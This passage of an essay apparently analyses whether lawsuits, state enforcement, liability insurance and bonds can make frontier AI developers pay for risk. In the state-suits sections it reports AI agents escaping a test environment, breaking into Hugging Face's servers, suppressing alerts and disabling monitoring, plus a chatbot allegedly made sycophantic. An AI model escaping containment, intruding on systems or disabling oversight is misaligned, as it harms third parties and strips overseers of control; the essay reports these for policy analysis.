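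Class actions work best for customers who all paid for the same thing. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge narrowed a proposed class action over how much use Anthropic advertised for its top plans, but let it proceed. Those subscribers paid a known price, but the harm from a data breach is harder to value. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a suit on behalf of thousands of users whose names, email addresses and locations hackers had seen, though many of them may never suffer anything worse than extra spam.

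A company can often use its terms of use to block a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone that AT&T had advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that AT&T could make its customers take such disputes to private arbitration individually, even though California law would have allowed a class action. OpenAI's terms have included a similar clause.

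Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitrations at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers. DoorDash's fees were $1,900 per case, or about $9.5 million in total, before an arbitrator heard any of the claims.

Bystanders have not agreed to arbitrate, but they may still be unable to sue as a class. In a federal class action for damages, the questions that all the victims share must outweigh the ones that differ between them. If each victim has to show which false answer she read and what she did because of it, a judge will probably refuse to let them sue together.

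Each class member must also have suffered a concrete harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to another business recover damages for the false marking. If a model would give false answers about millions of people, its developer could similarly argue that it has harmed only the people someone asked about.

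### Losses that nobody can trace

Suppose criminals commit 100,000 frauds a year, and a widely available AI model raises the number to 130,000. The model is responsible for 30,000 of those frauds, or 23%. To win damages, a victim normally has to show that she would more likely than not have kept her money without the model. If nothing distinguishes the extra frauds from the rest, each victim has only a 23% chance of being among the extra 30,000. All 130,000 victims would therefore lose their cases, and the developer would pay nothing.

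If the model instead raised the number of frauds to 230,000, the chance that it caused any one victim's loss would be 57%. In principle every victim could then win, and the developer would pay too much, because criminals would have defrauded 100,000 of them anyway. The developer would have the right incentive if it had to pay each victim 23% of her loss in the first case and 57% in the second, but American courts rarely divide damages this way.

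California's Supreme Court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). The plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriages, and nobody could tell which of about 200 manufacturers had made her pills. The court allowed such victims to collect from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market. That was reasonable because the pills were practically identical. AI models differ in how readily they help a fraudster, so a developer's market share would be a poor guide to the harm it had caused.

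A second problem for the fraud victims is that they have lost only money. When a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes in 2015 and 2016, local businesses lost many customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's highest court held that those businesses could not sue the gas company for negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. The court worried that it could find no sensible limit if it allowed such claims. An AI cyberattack that closed a port for a week would raise the same problem, because the port could show damage to its computers but most of the businesses waiting for goods could show only lost sales.

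Victims can still sue the fraudsters. But fraudsters are hard to find, and they are often abroad or have already spent the money.

### Harm with no legal claim

False information can do serious harm without giving anyone a claim. Mark Walters could at least sue OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT's false statement was about him, but a false statement about a vaccine or a voting deadline defames nobody. Even people who are physically injured may have no claim. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, partly because it had no duty to check the book's accuracy. An AI developer would certainly cite the case, though its position is weaker than a publisher's because its own system composes the answer.

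Among the harms that liability cannot reach, Weil counts misinformation and the harm a developer does by helping its rivals catch up, which pushes the leaders to hurry. In the second case, any injury would come from another company's later decision, and no victim could show that that company would otherwise have waited.

Slowing down may carry more legal risk than moving fast. AI users in Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies' public agreement to slow AI development illegally restrains competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

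Liability also does little to encourage safety research that everyone can copy. Suppose a new alignment method would cost $500 million to develop and would reduce expected liability by $200 million at each of five developers. Together they would save $1 billion, but none of them would pay for it alone. Weil suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy for research of this kind.

He also doubts that damages can restrain governments. The law protects them from many suits, and officials care more about political consequences than about money from the public budget. If a government took over the leading AI companies, liability would influence their behavior much less.

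### How a state can sue for everyone

Under consumer-protection laws, a state attorney general can usually seek a penalty for each violation, regardless of how much any one person lost. The state can also sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as safety or a usable road. A private person can normally do this only if the nuisance harmed her in a different way from everyone else, but the state can sue on behalf of the public and ask a judge to order the company to stop.

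Public suits can still come too late. In May 2026 California sued the genetic testing company 23andMe over a 2023 breach that exposed the data of nearly 7 million people, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data* (2026). By then 23andMe had gone bankrupt and changed its name.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its isolated environment and, without human direction, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

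On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its AI models' attacks on Hugging Face and other companies. Novak Jones (2026) reports in *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models’ Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies* that it was the first suit by a state over such attacks. Hugging Face could presumably sue over its own losses, but Bonta's complaint is about the danger to everyone else. The California Attorney General's Office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, a cost economists would call an externality.

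Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, by promising strong safeguards while inadequately overseeing tests of models it knew to be dangerous. He also alleges that these practices are a public nuisance because they endanger infrastructure, institutions and the public. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), he further alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas largely with blog posts and other public material.

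Bonta wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money that people and organisations lost because of them, and pay $2,500 for each violation. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profit it made from the practices, according to Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

The penalty could be trivial or very large, depending on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000 at $2,500 each. But in California's suit against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted about 275,000 misleading communications as violations, and an appeals court upheld $302 million of the penalties in 2022. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled 10 million Californians and imposed the full $2,500 for each, the company would owe $25 billion,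 or 2.9% of its $852 billion valuation.

OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It said it had published a technical report on the incident, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Courts do not always accept that an industry's usual practice is careful enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held a tug company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, even though most tug owners did not supply them. But that was a negligence case, and Bonta's deception claim depends more on what OpenAI told the public.

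Boone notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This might persuade a developer to publish less, and a company that says little about safety also makes fewer promises it could break. But silence carries a legal risk too, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information.

### Suits by other states

Eight other states had sued OpenAI on October 14 over harm to ChatGPT's users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT too agreeable and made it seem compassionate so that people would trust it and use it longer. They also allege that it reinforces delusions and gives dangerous medical advice. OpenAI said it had built protections for children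 into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

The eight states rely on consumer-protection laws, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). Under these laws, they don't have to prove much of what a bereaved family does, because a state can often win penalties for a misleading claim without showing that the claim caused a particular death.

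The plaintiffs want more than money, though. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they have asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Such an order would directly affect the pace of development. But the alleged harm is bad medical advice, and a judge may see little connection between that and a ban on self-improving AI.

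Florida sued first, in June. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, but the judge had not ruled by mid-November.

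After Florida made that request, OpenAI said it had paused the training of its most capable models and would not resume until it had better safeguards. Altman attributed the pause to a security breach, so the suit was probably not the main cause. Still, a company facing a request for a court order has good reason to show it has already stopped.

### Suing before the harm happens

On November 12 four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new frontier models. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's use of their own computers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites several incidents besides the one at Hugging Face, including unauthorised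 access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of their work, including Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

An order of this kind has two advantages over damages. A judge can issue it before a catastrophe, and its effect does not depend on how much the company can pay. For the company worth $900 billion in the earlier example, a three-month halt would cost $9 billion straight away.

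Courts deal mainly with harm that has happened or is about to happen. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 2010, holding that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone the right to sue. According to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers are doubtful about similar suits against AI developers.

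The nonprofits have a better case than the collider's opponents did. The physicists running the collider said it was safe, whereas the heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology might destroy humanity. And AI agents have already broken into other people's systems.

California law also helps the nonprofits. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The state's highest court accepted a loss of this kind in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The US Supreme Court was stricter in 2024, holding that an organisation cannot gain the right to sue in federal court just by spending money to oppose something.

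Even if the nonprofits can sue, they may not get the order they want. The incidents so far have done limited damage, and a judge who found them unlawful could order the companies to build more secure test environments instead of stopping all development. To get a complete halt, the nonprofits would need to persuade the judge that a catastrophe is likely, or that a small chance of one is enough. Hand's test would allow the second argument, since a 0.1% chance of $5 trillion in harm has an expected cost of $5 billion. But judges are reluctant to close a business over an event they consider improbable. An order would also bind only five companies, leaving Moonshot and other developers free to continue.

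### Tobacco, lead paint and opioids

Government lawsuits have produced large settlements. The US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. Thirty years later, Mississippi became the first state to sue the cigarette makers, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. At a discount rate of 10%, equal annual payments adding up to that amount would have been worth about $75 billion when the companies signed.

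Smokers paid most of the settlement. The leading companies immediately raised their prices by 45 cents a pack. On about 22 billion packs a year, that brought in roughly $10 billion, more than the average annual payment of $8.2 billion. The settlement therefore worked rather like a tax. It discouraged smoking by making cigarettes more expensive but cost shareholders little. The companies also gave up billboards and cartoon characters, but their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, mostly on discounts.

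Public nuisance was only one of the states' claims against the tobacco companies, and a federal judge in Texas dismissed it in 1997. Such claims have had mixed results since then. Oklahoma won $465 million from Johnson & Johnson in 2019 for the company's part in the opioid epidemic, but the state's highest court overturned the award two years later, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

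California's courts have been more receptive. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because they, or businesses they had acquired, had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous may therefore help him. But the local governments in the lead paint case first sued in 2000 and settled in 2019 for $305 million, more than forty years after the United States banned lead paint in homes.

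The opioid suits have raised much more, over $50 billion in settlements with manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies. That is still small compared with the harm. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the epidemic cost $504 billion in 2015 alone, although that figure includes deaths from heroin and other illegal opioids.

It is hard to tell how much these suits changed the companies' behavior. Opioid prescriptions peaked in 2012, before most of the suits began, and fell as doctors and regulators grew more cautious. The largest settlement, which took effect in 2022, required three distributors to share data to help them spot suspicious orders from pharmacies. Johnson & Johnson, which joined the same settlement, promised to stop selling opioids in the United States, but it had already stopped in 2020.

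## Can insurance make developers pay for risk in advance?

Damages may come decades late, as they did over lead paint, but a company with liability insurance pays a premium every year. In return, the insurer pays any damages up to an agreed limit. Trout cites an estimate that insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims, so most businesses bear the cost of liability mainly through their premiums.

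### How a premium can change a decision

Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion in damages. Its insurer expects to pay an average of $10 million a year, and charges $13 million to cover its costs and profit. A safeguard that costs $3 million a year would halve the risk. If the insurer can check that the safeguard works, it can take $5 million off the premium, saving the developer $2 million a year after the cost of the safeguard. The saving appears in this year's budget, so even a manager who expects to leave before any victim sues has a reason to want the safeguard.

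A premium also makes a company give more weight to damages that would come due years later. An insurer that earns 4% a year on its investments needs about $676 million today to pay $1 billion in ten years, whereas a company that discounts future costs at 10% values the same payment at about $386 million today. That company will probably think the insurance overpriced and may not buy it. Many policies also pay only for claims that arrive during the year they cover, so an insurer selling one has little reason to worry about an illness that victims will discover in 2040.

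Besides changing their prices, insurers can inspect a company, require safeguards, refuse to pay claims if the company drops those safeguards, or refuse to sell it a policy at all. Refusing cover is powerful when a business can't operate without it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying it. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so most of the world's tankers stopped taking Iranian cargoes.

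### How cover can weaken care

The developer in the first example buys the safeguard because the insurer can see it. If the insurer couldn't, the premium would stay at $13 million and the developer would have no financial reason to spend the $3 million. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

| Insurance | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Worth $3 million? |
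|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | Yes |
| Full cover, same premium whatever the developer does | Nothing | No |
| The same, but the developer pays the first $200 million of a loss | $1 million | No |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the safeguard | $5 million | Yes |

The deductible, the part of a loss that the developer pays itself, would have to be at least $600 million here to make the safeguard worth buying. A deductible that large would leave the developer with most of the risk it wanted to insure.

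Studies outside AI have found that insurance can increase harm or reduce it. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) found that deaths on American roads rose as more drivers took out insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) examined what happened after Michigan closed a state fund that had paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks without charging more for risky ones. Owners turned to private insurers, which did charge more for risky tanks, and costly leaks fell by more than 20%. An insurer can easily find out a tank's age and material, but judging an AI developer's safeguards is much harder.

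Insurance also does little to make developers pay for risk where liability is weak, because the premium reflects only what the insurer expects to pay. A harm that nobody can sue over adds nothing to the premium. If victims in the first example won only one case in ten, the expected payment would be $1 million a year, and halving the risk would save just $500,000 a year.

A policy limit has a similar effect. A 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster is an expected harm of $1 billion, but an insurer whose policy stops at $300 million expects to pay only $300,000. It would lose $300 million whether the disaster cost $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to ask for precautions that would only make the disaster smaller.

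### What insurers would cover in 2026

Most business insurance policies predate the widespread use of generative AI and don't mention it. According to EconoFact, cyber and general liability policies already cover many AI risks. Insurers call this silent cover, and many now want the option to end it.

State insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI losses from corporate policies, according to an April 23, 2026 report in The Information cited by CSIS. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. Approval allows an insurer to use the exclusion but doesn't require it to, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so. The 80% figure therefore doesn't measure how many businesses have lost coverage.

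EconoFact adds that an exclusion may be hard to apply when nobody can prove that AI was involved, for instance in writing the malware for a cyberattack. W.R. Berkley, another insurer, has proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. That wording could allow it to reject a claim merely because the plaintiff alleged AI was involved.

CSIS also reproduces a grid that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded. That count makes the gap look larger than it is, because most policies cover only a few kinds of loss. For example, the grid counts employment insurance as excluding a data breach even though cyber insurance would pay for it. General and product liability policies still covered injuries and property damage caused by faulty AI.

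Some specialists sell policies written for AI. Munich Re pays if a customer's system becomes less accurate than the two sides agreed. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. These policies mostly suit businesses that use AI. A $50 million payout would have covered one-thirtieth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

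OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to the Financial Times report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (2025). Another person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Even $300 million was 0.5% of the $60 billion that Semafor reported OpenAI had raised from investors.

CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, an insurance company that the developer owns. A captive can set money aside for claims, but the developer still bears the loss unless the captive passes some of it to outside insurers. Without outside insurers, the arrangement avoids moral hazard, but no independent insurer examines the developer's safeguards.

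### What Anthropic told investors about its cover

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Nolan quotes a further warning that "no single insurer" might have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophe, and that the whole industry might not either. Anthropic also doubted insurers' expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). None of these reports states how much cover the company has.

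Anthropic's insurance had already failed to pay the full settlement with authors in an ordinary lawsuit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies, such as airlines and nuclear operators, have no more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cut the $900 billion company's chance of a serious harm by 2 percentage points. The table shows how much that reduction could lower the company's premium if victims were certain to win and the harm exceeded the policy limit.

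| Policy limit | Largest saving on the premium |
|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million |
| $300 million | $6 million |
| $20 billion | $400 million |

Because the delay cost the company $9 billion, none of these savings would make waiting worthwhile. A $20 billion policy could justify the $50 million safeguard, but a policy like OpenAI's could not.

Developers' customers, rather than developers, bear much of the cost of insuring AI. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit what the company owes a business customer to the last twelve months of fees, except for some copyright and similar claims. A clinic might pay OpenAI $200,000 a year and owe a patient $5 million after the model gives bad advice. The clinic's insurer can normally try to recover what it pays from whoever was at fault, but it has no more rights than the clinic, so it could get at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The patient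 has not agreed to those terms and can still sue OpenAI directly. If insurers could tell which models were safer, they could also put pressure on developers by charging clinics less for using those models.

### Why generative AI is hard to insure

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the insurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. They include whether losses are random, how large they can be, whether customers can afford the premium, and whether the law allows the cover. In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, applied the criteria to generative AI and found that it failed three and that five more were hard to meet.

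Two of the failures are the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customers. CSIS is inconsistent about the third, naming the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another. The average is hard to estimate because losses vary so widely, as CSIS's examples show. Air Canada had to pay C$812 after its chatbot misinformed a passenger. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used AI to impersonate its executives. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion. The average of these three losses would be of little use to an insurer trying to predict the size of the next claim.

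An insurer can't easily see which AI models a customer uses or whether anyone checks their answers. This leads to adverse selection, where businesses with the riskiest systems are the most eager to buy insurance, which raises premiums and drives away careful businesses.

Some safety measures make it harder for insurers to price AI risk. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos model because it is so good at finding software vulnerabilities. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, concluded that restricted releases leave the industry to "price uncertainty rather than risk", according to CSIS. A developer could partly solve this problem by giving insurers' experts confidential access.

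### When one model fails for thousands of businesses

The size of the largest loss would matter less if failures were independent. An insurer covering 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI, would expect to pay $100 million a year. If it charged each business $13,000 a year, it would collect $130 million, and claims would exceed that in fewer than one year in 400.

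Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses rely on the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for everyone at once. The insurer still expects to pay $100 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. At $130 million a year in premiums, it would need 77 years to collect that much. These losses are correlated, so covering more businesses that use the same model doesn't make the insurer safer.

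The insurer needs almost $10 billion of capital to be sure of paying claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the annual cost rises by about $500 million. The premium then rises from $13,000 to at least $60,000 per business, for cover that pays out $10,000 a year on average, so many of the businesses would go uninsured.

An insurer can reduce this cost by using the same capital to cover hurricanes and car crashes, which are unlikely to happen in the same year as the model failure. American property and casualty insurers all share capital across risks this way. Trout puts their total capital at about $1.1 trillion and roughly estimates that they have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion in coverage. A $5 trillion cyberattack, as in Dean Ball's example, would cost insurers more than four times their capital if they had to pay for it.

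A developer's own insurer faces the same problem, because one fault in a model can lead to thousands of claims against the developer. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that helped OpenAI find insurance, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

CSIS thinks this makes AI harder to insure than cyberattacks, since a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others. But it also mentions the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Insurers still sell cyber cover after that outage, but it was easy to diagnose, and most of the machines were working again within days. If an AI model gave thousands of clinics the same subtly wrong advice, the error might go unnoticed for months.

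### Are insurers good regulators?

In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers do much of a regulator's job, because they estimate harm, decide which precautions are worth taking and investigate accidents. Insurers also lose money if they do the job badly. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades. Fire insurers founded the association that drafts many of the country's fire codes.

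Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that successes like these are exceptions. An insurer that spends $50 million finding out which safeguards work can't easily stop rivals from copying its discounts. Policies usually last a year, so a customer that has become safer with one insurer's help can take its better record to a cheaper insurer. When losses rise across an industry, insurers can often recover them by raising everyone's premiums.

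The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success. Insurers often reduce the carelessness that their cover causes. It is harder to tell whether a company with insurance does less harm than it would have done with liability alone. The evidence from Michigan's fuel tanks doesn't settle this, because the owners had cover both before and after the change.

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurance mostly failed to improve security. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about customers' defences and rarely enforced their requirements. They also reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance further attacks.

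Insurance can even hide what went wrong. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022), Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods describe how insurers direct hacked companies to lawyers, who control the technical investigation. The lawyers may tell the investigators not to write a full report, to keep the findings from future plaintiffs. The insurer saves on damages but loses information that could have prevented the next attack.

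CSIS accepts this history but remains optimistic. It blames the failure on a lack of shared incident data, common standards and reliable ways to check customers' claims about their security. It wants governments to help provide all three for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form. Better data would help insurers set prices, but it wouldn't stop them from competing for customers by asking less of them.

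### How directors' insurance blunts deterrence

Companies also buy insurance for their directors and executives, mainly against suits by shareholders. Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people throughout this market for *Ensuring Corporate Misconduct* (2010). They found that insurers tried to charge riskier companies more but hardly ever monitored managers or required changes to how they ran the business. Managers choose the policy with shareholders' money, so they have little reason to pick an insurer that interferes, and the premium is too small to change how a large company behaves.

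In an earlier example, releasing early and waiting were each worth $1 million to an executive, because waiting cut her chance of losing $50 million by 2 percentage points. If $20 million of that loss came from a shareholder suit and insurance paid it, waiting would be worth only $600,000 to her, and she would release early. The policy would probably exclude deliberate fraud, but the exclusion would usually apply only after a court had found fraud, and most cases settle before then.

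Directors' policies usually exclude claims for bodily injury, so this problem mainly concerns investor suits alleging that executives hid a danger. Baker and Griffith want companies to publish what they pay for this insurance, so that investors can see how risky the insurer thinks the managers are. Sellers notes that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for its directors' insurance. That may reveal little about its safety, because a company about to list its shares can expect more shareholder suits anyway.

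### Trout's conditions

Trout tries to explain why insurance improves safety in some industries and not in others. He starts with the reasons a company might take too little care. Insurance can help only if those reasons affect the insurer less than they affect the company.

He finds several such reasons in frontier AI: the race for customers, the temptation to copy rivals' safety research, founders' overconfidence about rare disasters, and the damage that one developer's accident could do to the reputation of all. An insurer that covers several developers doesn't care which one wins the race. Regulators also make insurers prepare for unlikely losses. European insurers, for example, must hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it should come only once in 200 years.

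Whether the insurer then improves safety depends on who is insured, the risk, the kind of insurer and the market's structure. Trout expects insurance to help most with rare disasters that hurt bystanders, because developers' customers do little to discourage them. He would prefer a single insurer for the leading developers, because it would keep the full benefit of any safety research it paid for and no developer could leave for a less demanding rival. Ideally, it would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. But a mutual owned by five developers might set standards that suit them, or use the standards to keep out start-ups.

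Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier AI considerably safer, but that the market won't produce the right kind on its own. Existing policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, so they wouldn't cover many of the catastrophes people fear from AI.

He was surprised to find that inability to pay was not the main problem, at least for losses of $20 billion. The largest technology companies could easily pay that much, and so could Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, a premium of a few hundred million dollars probably wouldn't change their behaviour either, so the benefit of insurance would have to come from the insurer's inspections, research and power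 to refuse cover.

A single insurer that covered rival companies could at least make them wait together. In the earlier example of two competitors, a three-month delay cost a company $9 billion if it waited alone but $900 million if both waited. But if the insurer covered each company for $20 billion, the delay would save it only about $400 million per company in expected claims. Each company would rather pay $400 million more in premiums than wait, and the insurer would lose nothing by agreeing. The insurer would have a financial reason to insist on the delay only if waiting cut the chance of disaster by more than 4.5 percentage points.

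The insurer could still demand cheaper precautions, such as outside tests or better protection against theft. But a developer that disliked the conditions could go without the policy, so Trout wants the law to require catastrophe cover.

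## Can bonds or compulsory financial security close the gap?

American oil producers and nuclear operators already have to show that they could pay for at least some of the damage they might cause. The law accepts several kinds of security, and the kind a company uses affects who loses money after a disaster and therefore who has a reason to monitor the company.

### Who loses the money?

The simplest bond is a cash deposit. The developer puts money in an account it can't touch, and victims can claim it even if the developer goes bankrupt. The developer bears the whole loss.

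A surety bond is a guarantee from another company, usually an insurer. Under the standard bond form of the Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, the producer and the surety both owe the state the full amount unless the producer follows the rules. A surety that pays can normally demand the money back from the producer. It loses money only if the producer can't repay it, so it has at least as much reason to care about the producer's finances as about the producer's safety. Under an ordinary insurance policy, the insurer can't normally recover a payment from the customer, so it has more reason to care about safety.

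In an industry pool, every member pays when one of them causes a disaster. With a catastrophe bond, investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified kind of disaster happens. They study the risk before they buy and can sell the bond afterwards, but they usually have no power over how the developer behaves.

| Security | Who loses money after a disaster | Who has a reason to watch the developer |
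|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The developer | Its own managers and shareholders |
| Surety bond | The developer, or the surety if the developer can't repay it | The surety |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, above any deductible | The insurer |
| Industry pool | All the developers | Its rivals |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | Investors, mostly before they buy |

### What a $20 billion bond would change

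Suppose a developer must maintain a $20 billion bond at a cost of 5% a year, or $1 billion. The cost is the extra return the money could have earned elsewhere if the developer deposits cash, or the surety's fee if it buys a surety bond. Oil producers often pay less than 5%. *Direct Testimony of Trevor Gilstrap* (2025), given to New Mexico's oil regulator, says that sureties typically charge 2.5% to 3.5% a year or more, which would be $500 million to $700 million or more on $20 billion. But sureties know what it costs to plug an oil well, and they may also ask for collateral.

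A charge of $1 billion a year doesn't by itself make a developer careful. Suppose a developer has a 3% chance each year of causing a disaster that would use up the bond and bankrupt the company, and a safeguard would cut that chance to 1%. A surety that charges everyone 5% of the bond collects $1 billion whether or not the developer adopts the safeguard. A surety that charges the chance of a disaster plus 2 percentage points would lower its fee from 5% to 3% if the developer adopted it.

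| Type of bond | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | Reward for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surety bond with a flat fee | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| Surety bond with a fee that reflects risk | $1 billion | $600 million | $400 million |
| Cash deposit, including the expected loss of the deposit | $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $400 million |

The cash deposit gives the developer a reason to take care because the developer can lose it. Tying up the money costs $1 billion whether or not the developer takes care, but taking care reduces the expected loss from $600 million to $200 million.

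If a flat charge starts only when the developer deploys its model, it gives the developer a small reason to wait, because a three-month delay would save $250 million. Even with another $400 million for the lower risk, the total saving would be far below the $9 billion that such a delay cost the $900 billion company in the earlier example.

The bond also matters less to a rich developer than the table suggests. Anthropic could already lose $20 billion in court, so the bond would put little more at stake, though it would make payment quicker and more certain. With the bond, a start-up with $1 billion would have 20 times as much at stake as it does now.

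### What happened when Texas required bonds

Oil producers are supposed to plug their wells when production ends, because an open well can leak into groundwater. Plugging earns nothing, so a producer close to bankruptcy may leave the job to the state. In 2001, Texas legislators responded by extending a partial bond requirement to all oil and gas producers. Boomhower (2019) studied the effects of this change in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

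The rule took effect in March 2002, but each producer had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The regulator assigns the renewal months and producers can't change them. So for a year, Boomhower could compare the output of producers that had posted bonds with the output of similar producers that hadn't yet, in the same month and at the same oil price.

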